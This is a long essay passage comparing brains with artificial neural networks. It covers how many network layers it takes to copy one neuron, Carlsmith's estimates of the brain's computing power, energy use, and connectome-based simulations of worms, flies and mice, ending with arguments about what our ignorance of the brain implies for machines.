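A neuron receives most of its inputs on its dendrites, branching fibres that carry thousands of synapses. If dendrites only passed these inputs on to be added up, one unit of an artificial network would be a reasonable model of a neuron.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained networks to copy a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from the fifth layer of a rat's cortex. In the procedure described in their 2020 preprint of the same title, they sent random patterns of spikes to synapses all over the simulated cell and recorded its voltage and output. A network then received the same inputs and had to predict whether the cell would spike in each millisecond.

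They first tried the method on a textbook model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and spikes when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit copied it almost perfectly. Many larger networks failed to copy the detailed cell before one with seven layers of 128 units succeeded. Given one moment when the cell spiked and another when it did not, this network rated a spike as more likely at the first 99 per cent of the time. The published paper gives the required depth as five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the Jerusalem research centre where all three worked, gives the size as 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron.

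Most of this complexity came from one type of receptor, NMDA. Its current depends on the voltage of the membrane around it, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The current also lasts tens of milliseconds, which lets the dendrite combine signals that arrive at different times. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units copied it just as well.

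Beniaguev and colleagues warned that the size of their network was only an upper limit, since their training might have missed a smaller one that worked. In 2024, Aaron Spieler and colleagues presented a smaller one, a model neuron that has slowly fading internal memories and adds up its inputs in two stages. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the earlier network had millions. The earlier network therefore needed much of its depth because it was a type of network that did not suit the task.

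Other work suggests that human neurons are more complicated than rat neurons. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports electrical spikes inside the dendrites of neurons in slices of living human cortex. These spikes were largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and became smaller as it grew stronger. A dendrite like this can respond strongly to either of two inputs alone but weakly to both together, a rule known as exclusive-or.

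A unit that only adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot follow the rule of responding to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. If the two weights are a and b and the threshold is t, then t cannot be less than zero, because the unit must not respond when it has no input. Both a and b must be greater than t, because the unit must respond to each input alone. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also responds to both inputs together.

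The team demonstrated exclusive-or in a computer model built from its recordings, Medical Xpress (2020) reported. The model shows what these dendrites could do, but Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, told ECN Berlin that nobody yet knew how they operate when the whole brain is active. The discovery increases the computation needed to copy a neuron, but artificial networks can already compute exclusive-or with only a few extra units.

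Two studies from 2024 suggest that individual human neurons can do more computation than rodent ones. Stefano Masoli and colleagues compared Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum at the back of the brain, and calculated that the dendrites of human cells could process about 6.5 times as many input patterns as those of mouse cells. Ido Aizenbud, working with the Jerusalem group, found that simulated human cortical neurons were harder for artificial neural networks to copy than rat ones, largely because the human cells have bigger and more branched dendrites. If the brain uses this extra capacity, estimates based on rat neurons are somewhat too low for people.

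### Astrocytes

Roughly half the cells in the brain are not neurons. These include astrocytes, star-shaped cells that supply neurons with energy and clear away used chemical messengers. A single human astrocyte may touch up to two million synapses. Astrocytes' calcium levels rise and fall in response to nearby activity, and they can release chemicals that change how neurons behave, although they do not send spikes along fibres as neurons do.

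In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues found that astrocytes help zebrafish larvae decide when to give up. They held the fish still and showed them a moving display that responded to their attempts to swim, so that the fish seemed to move forward. When the display stopped responding, the fish struggled harder for a while and then stopped trying. Calcium built up in the astrocytes during the failed attempts. Disabling the astrocytes made fish less likely to give up, and artificially activating them made fish stop swimming.

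Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov proposed in 2025 that astrocytes may also help to store memories. In their mathematical model, an astrocyte links the many synapses it touches, so a network can store more memories than its neurons could alone. The fish experiment is evidence that astrocytes affect behaviour, but this model of memory storage is still a hypothesis.

A machine that copied only the neurons might therefore leave out something useful, such as the tally of failed attempts. But a program can keep a tally without an astrocyte, and the fish's tally changes over seconds, which is very slow for a computer. Astrocytes may add little to the computing needed to imitate the brain, even if they make it much harder to understand.

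### The ten-layer argument

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever used the speed of neurons to argue that artificial networks can match quick human judgements. He had been making the argument for years. Slides of his that Guerzhoy used in a Toronto course, Guerzhoy and Sutskever's *Overview* (2016), set it out in roughly these steps:

1. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
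2. In a tenth of a second, therefore, at most ten neurons can fire one after another.
3. One layer of an artificial network can do the work of one such step.
4. So a large ten-layer network can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

Many neurons can fire at once, and a network can do their work in parallel within a layer. It needs depth because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, an interview with Beyer (2015), Sutskever put the depth needed at 10 or 15 layers and said that this belief had motivated his work with Alex Krizhevsky on the network that became AlexNet. He described the argument as an old one. In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard reasoned that because people perform complex acts within a few hundred milliseconds, the brain must complete them in fewer than about a hundred steps.

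Experiments suggest that some judgements take very few steps. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether each contained an animal. Electrical recordings from the scalp differed between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds. At ten milliseconds a step, that is only about fifteen steps. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, so the limit of 100 is not exact, but a judgement this fast can't depend on thousands of neurons firing in turn.

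The third step is weaker, because it treats a neuron as equivalent to one artificial unit. If copying a neuron takes five to eight layers, copying ten neurons in a row takes

10 × 5 = 50 to 10 × 8 = 80 layers.

This is only a rough conversion. The figure of five to eight layers comes from one type of network copying one type of cell, and Spieler's more compact model suggests that a better design would need fewer. Some of the layers track the timing of inputs to the nearest millisecond, which a judgement about a photograph may not require. But human neurons may need more layers than rat neurons, and ten steps in the brain may include loops that send signals back to earlier neurons. The conversion also assumes that the network has to reproduce every neuron's response, although Sutskever's conclusion requires only that it gets the task right.

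Fifty to eighty layers is not many by current standards. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network from 2015, has 152. A language model also runs through all its layers again for each token it produces, so a model with 80 layers that writes 100 tokens of reasoning goes through 8,000 layers in sequence. The correction therefore changes Sutskever's number but does not weaken his conclusion much.

People can recognise a face in a tenth of a second, but most of what they call judgement takes longer. If a nurse looks at a patient for five seconds before she feels that something is wrong, her neurons have had time for about 500 steps. An artificial network that used five to eight layers to copy each step would need 2,500 to 4,000 layers. A machine can provide this depth by running a smaller network repeatedly, much as the brain reuses its neurons.

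Like the universal approximation theorem, the argument doesn't show how to find suitable weights. In the 2024 talk, Sutskever imagined copying a person's connections into the artificial network, which nobody can yet do. The alternative is training, and he told Beyer that once a model can represent a good solution, what remains is to get the data and train it. Millions of labelled photographs were available for vision, but for rare diseases getting the data is the main difficulty.

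### Carlsmith's estimates

The most thorough estimate of the whole brain's computation is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Drawing on conversations with more than thirty experts, Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a person can, given the right software. The minimum may be lower. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few a better designer could use.

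He used four methods and trusts the mechanistic method most. It adds up the computation needed to model the signals that pass between cells. A process inside a cell can affect how well a person does a task only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives the figures.

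The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying these gives the number of times a spike arrives at a synapse each second:

10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13 to 10^15 × 1 = 10^15.

A simple model uses one operation for each signal that arrives at a synapse, changing the receiving neuron's total by the strength of the synapse. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case the real effect is more complicated. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for all the brain's synapses. He adds 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. For 10^11 neurons, this also comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

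Learning could add more computation, since synapses change with experience, but many of the changes are slow, and he thinks the same range plausibly covers them. He treats astrocytes and other forms of signalling similarly, because most are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, or less clearly connected with performance. If every synapse needed its own astrocyte signal, and the computer updated each signal once a second with ten operations, that would add 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which is still inside the range.

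The functional method estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from a part whose job computers can already do. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work, which he took to be detecting edges and motion, with 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, energy use, neurons or synapses, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object will be. Scaling up from networks that predict the retina's output more fully gives estimates of 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight, partly because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain and learns less.

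The limit method uses physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a small minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

If imitating the brain takes no more than about one operation for each bit it erases, this also limits the FLOP/s required. Carlsmith considers that condition likely to hold but does not regard the method as airtight. The fourth method estimates how much the brain computes from how much information moves between its parts. He discusses it only briefly and had not checked the existing estimates.

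Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 per cent. He adds that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### How much the unknown biology could add

Work on single neurons poses the most detailed challenge to Carlsmith's mechanistic range. He noted that running the large network of Beniaguev and colleagues for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons could take about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^10 per neuron. This is ten thousand times the top of his range.

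Spieler's result, which came after Carlsmith's report, removes most of the difference. If a computer uses each of that model's 10,000 numbers about once every millisecond, simulating a neuron takes 10^4 × 10^3 = 10^7 FLOP/s, and simulating the whole brain takes about 10^18 FLOP/s. Even this is probably too high, because only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are tiny cells in the cerebellum with a few short dendrites. If only the cortical neurons need such a detailed model, simulating them takes 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

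Other discoveries could raise the figure again. Neurons might, for instance, perform useful calculations with molecules inside the cell, much faster than anyone now suspects. The figure could also be much lower. Neurons are noisy, and many carry similar signals, so a program might do the work of a thousand of them without modelling each one. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one.

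### Comparison with the machines of 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, a chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10^14 FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform 4 × 10^17. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 at the precision commonly used to train AI. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, one H100 performs as many operations per second as a machine would need to match a person.

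A single H100 chip doesn't have enough memory to store the brain's connections. Storing the strength of 10^14 synapses at one byte each takes 100,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80, so memory alone would require 1,250 chips. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synapses in a brain-sized simulation, so his program recomputed the connections at every step. A program that did a person's tasks differently from the brain might need much less memory, or might need more.

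Training is a better comparison for learned judgement, which a person takes decades to acquire. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s a brain performs roughly 10^24 operations by the age of thirty. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification passed on in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The largest models may have used more, since Kaplan wrote "most".

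The table compares 10^26 operations with a human life under different assumptions about the brain.

| Basis of the estimate | Brain's FLOP/s | Operations in 30 years | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^13 | 10^22 | 1/10,000 |
| Carlsmith's central judgement | 10^15 | 10^24 | 1/100 |
| Top of the mechanistic range | 10^17 | 10^26 | equal |
| Spieler's compact model for every neuron | 10^18 | 10^27 | 10 times |
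| Beniaguev's large network for every neuron | 10^21 | 10^30 | 10,000 times |

On the central estimate, developers may already use up to a hundred times as many operations to train a model as a person's brain performs in thirty years. If such a model still judges worse than a person at some task, the reason is probably a worse way of learning or the wrong data, rather than a lack of computing. The estimate in the last row would mean that machines have had only a ten-thousandth of the computing they need, but it counts the operations needed to copy every neuron with a network now known to be wasteful.

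The comparison also leaves out the computation that evolution did before the person was born. The totals for brains and machines cover different activities, too. Over thirty years, a person's brain uses much of its computation for seeing, moving and sleeping, while a language model uses its training computation to process more text than anyone could read.

### Twenty watts

Critics of AI often point out that the brain runs on only about 20 watts. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, or 35 times as much. The 1,250 chips needed to store every synapse would use up to 875 kilowatts, nearly 44,000 times as much as a brain.

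Training widens the gap in energy use. A brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours over thirty years. Training a model with 10^26 operations on H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would use about 49 gigawatt-hours, more than 9,000 times as much. However, a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas every new doctor has to grow up and go to medical school. With 10,000 copies in use, each copy's share of the training energy is slightly less than what a brain uses in thirty years.

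How the brain's energy efficiency compares with a chip's depends on how much the brain computes. If it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it gets about 35 times as many operations from a joule as an H100 does. At 10^17 the advantage is 3,500 times, but at 10^13 the H100 is more efficient. One likely reason for the brain's efficiency is that synapses both store information and help process it, while conventional chips spend much of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Some experimental chips copy the brain's arrangement.

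The energy gap between brains and computers may determine whether replacing a person with a machine is worth the money. It does not limit how good the machine's judgement can be, because a data centre can draw a gigawatt, as much power as 50 million brains use.

### Why more power does not supply the program

Moravec estimated in 1988 that 10^13 operations a second would match a human brain, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2002, but nobody knew how to program one to think like a person. His estimate may also have been too low. In 2021, Yudkowsky criticized more broadly the use of the brain's computing power to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. He argued that machines use computing so differently from brains that the brain's total is a poor guide to how much a machine will need.

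Carlsmith did not offer his estimate as a forecast, and it is open to the same criticism if someone uses it as one. He warned that the right software "may be very hard to create" and that his figures do not imply that human-level AI is near. He also pointed out that training usually takes far more computing than running the finished program. ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 operations to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

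More computing power helps in the search for a program because developers can train larger networks and try more ideas. But much of the recent progress has come from better methods. Kaplan says rapid improvements in algorithms allowed Claude models to advance on fewer than 10^26 operations, though he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He also compared three versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital reported that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities after reinforcement learning.

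Chess illustrates how much computation a better program can save. In 1997 Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with results worthy of a top grandmaster while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Better software had made up for a ten-thousandfold difference in search speed, which is as large as the gap between Carlsmith's highest mechanistic estimate and the 10^21 FLOP/s needed to run Beniaguev's network for every neuron.

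## What neuroscience cannot yet explain, and what follows for machines

The brain is one possible source of better software. An emulation of the kind Chalmers described would need an accurate copy of the brain but no explanation of how the brain makes judgements. Researchers have started with animals whose nervous systems are small enough to map completely.

### The worm

The first connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them, was of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published it in 1986. The project took 15 years because the team had to trace the neurons by hand through printed microscope images (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

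Forty years later, nobody has turned the map into a complete working simulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls but does not yet follow smells or learn as real worms do. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm responds to simple sensory signals and crawls in a realistic zigzag.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether the map predicts how signals spread. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow when active. In 113 of these worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

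The team then activated the same neurons in a computer model built from the connectome, and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. A standard measure of agreement is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the map and predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The connectome model scored below 0, so it predicted the size of responses less accurately than always guessing the average. Still, pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones.

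One problem is that the map shows where two neurons touch but not always what the contact does. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY with another. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding new connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.

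Some signals travelled outside the wiring. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and can affect cells the releasing neuron does not touch. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and none leads directly to the neurons URX, ADL or AWB, yet all three responded strongly when the team activated RID. In mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly, the responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides.

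The experiment has limits. The altered worms were less active than normal ones, the team held them still, and some of the disagreement may come from wrong timing assumptions in the model. Drifting molecules may also matter less in a large brain, where they have further to travel, although mammals have neuropeptides too. Even so, a complete map of only 302 neurons left out signals that strongly affect the animal's brain activity.

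But a computer could simulate those signals once programmers had the data. When Randi and colleagues built a simulation from their own measurements instead of the map, it predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the connectome model did.

### The fruit fly

The largest complete connectome is that of a male fruit fly. It covers the brain and the nerve cord that controls the body, and contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The best-known models use an earlier map of a female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

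*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned the female map into a working model. Its neurons are simple, close to the textbook kind that adds up its inputs and spikes at a threshold. An incoming spike raises or lowers a neuron's voltage, depending on which chemical the sending neuron is thought to release, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between the two cells. The team took almost every number from earlier work and adjusted only one, the effect of a single synapse.

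A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 had one. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but always answering "no effect" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 per cent. The model's detection of 10 of the 14 types that had an effect, with only one false alarm, is more telling.

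The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Experiments with living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction. Researchers had previously thought that these neurons attract flies to food with a little salt.

The team could test 164 of the predictions, and 91 per cent of those were right, or 84 per cent without the 106-type experiment. The model did badly with neurons that inhibit others, because its neurons are silent until activated and inhibition cannot make a silent neuron quieter. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea, which probably works through neuropeptides.

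These figures do not mean that wiring explains a fly's brain much better than a worm's, because the two teams asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron responds or a movement happens, in two circuits that biologists already knew well. Randi and colleagues asked how large the response is, across most of the worm's head. A wiring map may help predict which neurons take part in a reflex but be of little use for predicting anything else.

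In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead used training to make up for missing measurements. They built a network with the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. The wiring map left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, and nobody had measured them all. The team set these numbers by training the network to detect movement in video clips, just as training sets the weights of an ordinary AI.

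The team used no recordings of brain activity in training, but the network's neurons came to behave much like the fly's. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Biologists already knew which change 32 types of neuron respond to, and the trained networks, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. They also identified the neurons that detect the direction of movement. The networks predicted direction poorly when they had the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, or when they were trained with only a rough version of the wiring.

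A wiring diagram is much more useful if researchers also know what the circuit is for. The task of detecting movement is easy to state, and a computer can score each attempt at it. Researchers have neither the wiring diagram nor an exact statement of the task for the brain circuits an editor uses to choose between manuscripts.

### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans itself and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company connected the brain model of Shiu and colleagues to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model, and a few of its output neurons make the body turn, walk,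 groom or feed.

Other researchers had already trained the body's controllers to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. They also fed in activity from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but described it as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly changed what the fly did.

The critical essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that much the same video could have come from a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk forward. If so, the video is not evidence that the copied brain was doing anything useful. The essay also points out that the model lacks the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord, which turn a command to walk into the movements of six legs. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon,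 wrote that he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

The criticism is fair, and Eon concedes most of it in its own account. But the script also shows how little of a brain a machine may need to match some of an animal's behaviour. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks, flies and uses its eyes to steer. An artificial network trained on the movements of real flies controls it without copying a fly's brain.

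### Mice, people and missing data

In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They had no complete wiring diagram, so they combined partial data on cell types and the pathways between regions. The run showed that a supercomputer could handle a model of this size and detail. The team did not test whether the model could recognise an object, learn from a mistake or choose between two paths, so we cannot tell from this work whether the model has any of a mouse's abilities.

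The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have checked and corrected only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human piece.

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. The worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human brain with 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects that the price will fall towards $1 by 2030, which would bring the human map down to about $86 billion. Storing the images would take at least a zettabyte (a billion terabytes).

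Recording a working brain is harder than mapping a dead one, because a microscope can take years to scan a preserved brain. Nobody has yet recorded nearly all the neurons of any animal at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain. Most of these recordings last minutes or hours, and most are too slow to detect individual spikes.

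Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to better brain models is a lack of data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Researchers rarely have both a map of an animal's brain and a recording of that brain's activity, and they have few measurements of neuropeptides and similar molecules. They also don't know which details a copy of a brain needs. The report recommends studying this in small animals first, and its summary estimates that emulating an insect-sized brain would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

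### A microprocessor as a test

More data might not bring understanding. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that ran early home computers and games consoles. Using a simulation, they could record every one of the chip's 3,510 transistors while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

Neuroscientists often learn what part of a brain does by studying what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games. A transistor in such a chip does a simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, and disabling it stops any game that depends on that job. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that these were the *Donkey Kong* transistors.

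They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, measured rhythms in whole regions of the chip, and searched for patterns across all the recordings. The analyses found plenty of structure but did not reveal how the chip works. An engineer would explain that its parts, such as registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic, carry out instructions one after another.

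Methods that fail on a microprocessor might still work on a brain, because the two differ. Disabling one transistor often stops the whole chip, for example, while a brain usually keeps working after it loses a neuron. But the experiment shows that these methods can produce convincing results that are wrong, even with perfect recordings. We should therefore be cautious when a brain scan seems to show where intuition happens.

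Enthusiasts made the simulation by photographing the chip and tracing its wiring, much as neuroscientists map a worm's nervous system, and it ran the games. This worked because every transistor is a switch of a known kind, so the wiring determined nearly everything else about how the chip behaved. But the worm's neurons differ from one another in ways the map does not show.

### Comparing AI models with brains

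Other researchers compare artificial networks with brains directly. They show the same pictures to a network and to a monkey, and record the activity of the network's units and of the monkey's neurons. Then they try to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the units:

predicted response of neuron i = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activities of the network's units, and a computer chooses the weights w to fit the neuron's responses to some of the pictures. Researchers then test how well the formula predicts the neuron's responses to other pictures.

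In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in the part of a monkey's cortex that deals with objects. The best network accounted for about half the variation in those responses, although nobody had trained it to resemble a brain. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported something similar for language. On some brain recordings of people reading, the best language models predicted nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to predict.

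Some of that success came from the way researchers tested the models. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined one of the main sets of recordings. Researchers had put sentences from the same passage in both the data used to fit the weights and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings whatever they mean. With the data divided this way, a simple formula that used only how close together in time the sentences were predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

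Kohitij Kar and colleagues at York University in Toronto pointed out a different weakness in the usual test, which measures how well the network's units predict the brain's neurons. They also measured how well the neurons predict the units. Many units were hard to predict, which means that the networks used features with no apparent counterpart in the recorded brain area. The usual test cannot detect such features. If a network has 1,000 features and only 100 of them match the brain's, it can still predict the brain perfectly, because the prediction formula gives the other 900 a weight of zero.

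Even a match in both directions would not prove that two systems work the same way. *Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, compares two historical cases of copying. In one, European potters spent centuries trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain. The more properties a sample shared with the original, such as whiteness and translucency, the surer they could be that they had made the same substance.

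Engineers in the Soviet Union and its allies built computers that ran the same programs as the IBM System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s. Guest and colleagues call two computers functionally equivalent if every program that runs on one also runs on the other and gives the same output for the same input. The engineers achieved this well enough to run IBM's software, but some of their copies had quite different circuits. RCA, an American rival of IBM, advertised that its compatible machines were different inside.

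Guest and colleagues argue that researchers who believe the mind is a kind of computer cannot infer from similar outputs that a network and a brain share a mechanism, because many different mechanisms can compute the same thing. Like the comparison with tide tables, this argument counts against using language models as theories of the brain, but not against the possibility of a machine that gives the same answers by a different mechanism.

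Mechanism might affect performance indirectly, though. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but the diary contains much less information than the writer's brain. If someone asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, the model would probably make something up, whereas a faithful copy of the brain would remember the event or report that it could not.

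The example shows that copying some of a system's outputs may not be enough to predict its behaviour in new situations. But most judgements do not depend on a particular person's memories. A machine that assesses patients can learn from thousands of doctors and from what later happened to the patients, so it does not need to reproduce everything any one doctor knows. We can test whether it copes with an unfamiliar case without knowing how similar it is to a brain.

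### Three arguments from ignorance

People draw opposite conclusions from these gaps in knowledge. Engineers have clearly built some abilities without first understanding them, so our not understanding intuition does not prove that machines cannot have it, though some people argue that it does.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a process like natural selection to design an electronic circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He used a chip whose connections a computer can rearrange. The computer tried random arrangements, kept those that did best, and made new ones by combining and slightly changing them. After several thousand generations, this produced a circuit that did the job almost perfectly with a few dozen components. The circuit had no clock, which engineers would normally use to time the tones.

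Thompson could not fully explain how the circuit worked. Some components had no wired path to the output, but the circuit did worse without them. Steve Byrnes notes in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that the circuit behaved differently on supposedly identical chips and seems to have used electrical side effects that designers try to avoid.

Large language models are a more familiar example, since training produces programs whose rules nobody wrote down. Trial and correction can therefore find a working method that the designers don't understand, but only if there is a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. Thompson could score every circuit in seconds because he knew which tone he had played. Hiring decisions and medical advice can't be scored that quickly, which is a more serious obstacle than our ignorance of the brain.

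Thompson's circuit also offers some support for the view that human intuition rests on unknown biological mechanisms. Evolution need not produce a tidy design, and the brain may rely on side effects of living cells just as the circuit relied on side effects of the chip. A copy of only the circuit's official wiring would not have worked. But anyone who only needed to tell the two tones apart could buy an ordinary part that does it.

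A second argument runs in the opposite direction: neuroscientists have found nothing special in the brain, so nothing special is there. How much a failed search tells us depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that the brain uses some unknown mechanism that matters for judgement. If existing methods had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, their failure lowers the probability to

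(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47 per cent.

If they had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, failing to find it would lower the probability to about 9 per cent. Since nobody has recorded more than a small part of a mammal's brain in detail, their chance of finding many possible mechanisms is probably closer to 10 per cent than to 90. Even for the worm, the wiring diagram was available for decades before anyone measured how much signalling it left out.

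The brain is probably "special" in the sense that it contains many important things researchers have not yet discovered. It would be special in a stronger sense if it contained something no computer could imitate. Neuropeptides, spikes in dendrites and the slow signals of astrocytes all surprised researchers in some way, but each turned out to be ordinary chemistry or electricity that a program can represent. This record does not prove that the next discovery will be similar, but it is better evidence than a mere failure to find anything.

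The third argument is that we must understand the brain before we can match it. Byrnes replies that we need to understand only what a brain circuit usefully does, which may be much simpler than how it does it. His example is a group of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have studied the group for decades and still cannot fully explain how it produces its steady rhythm, but a programmer can produce a steady rhythm with one line of code.

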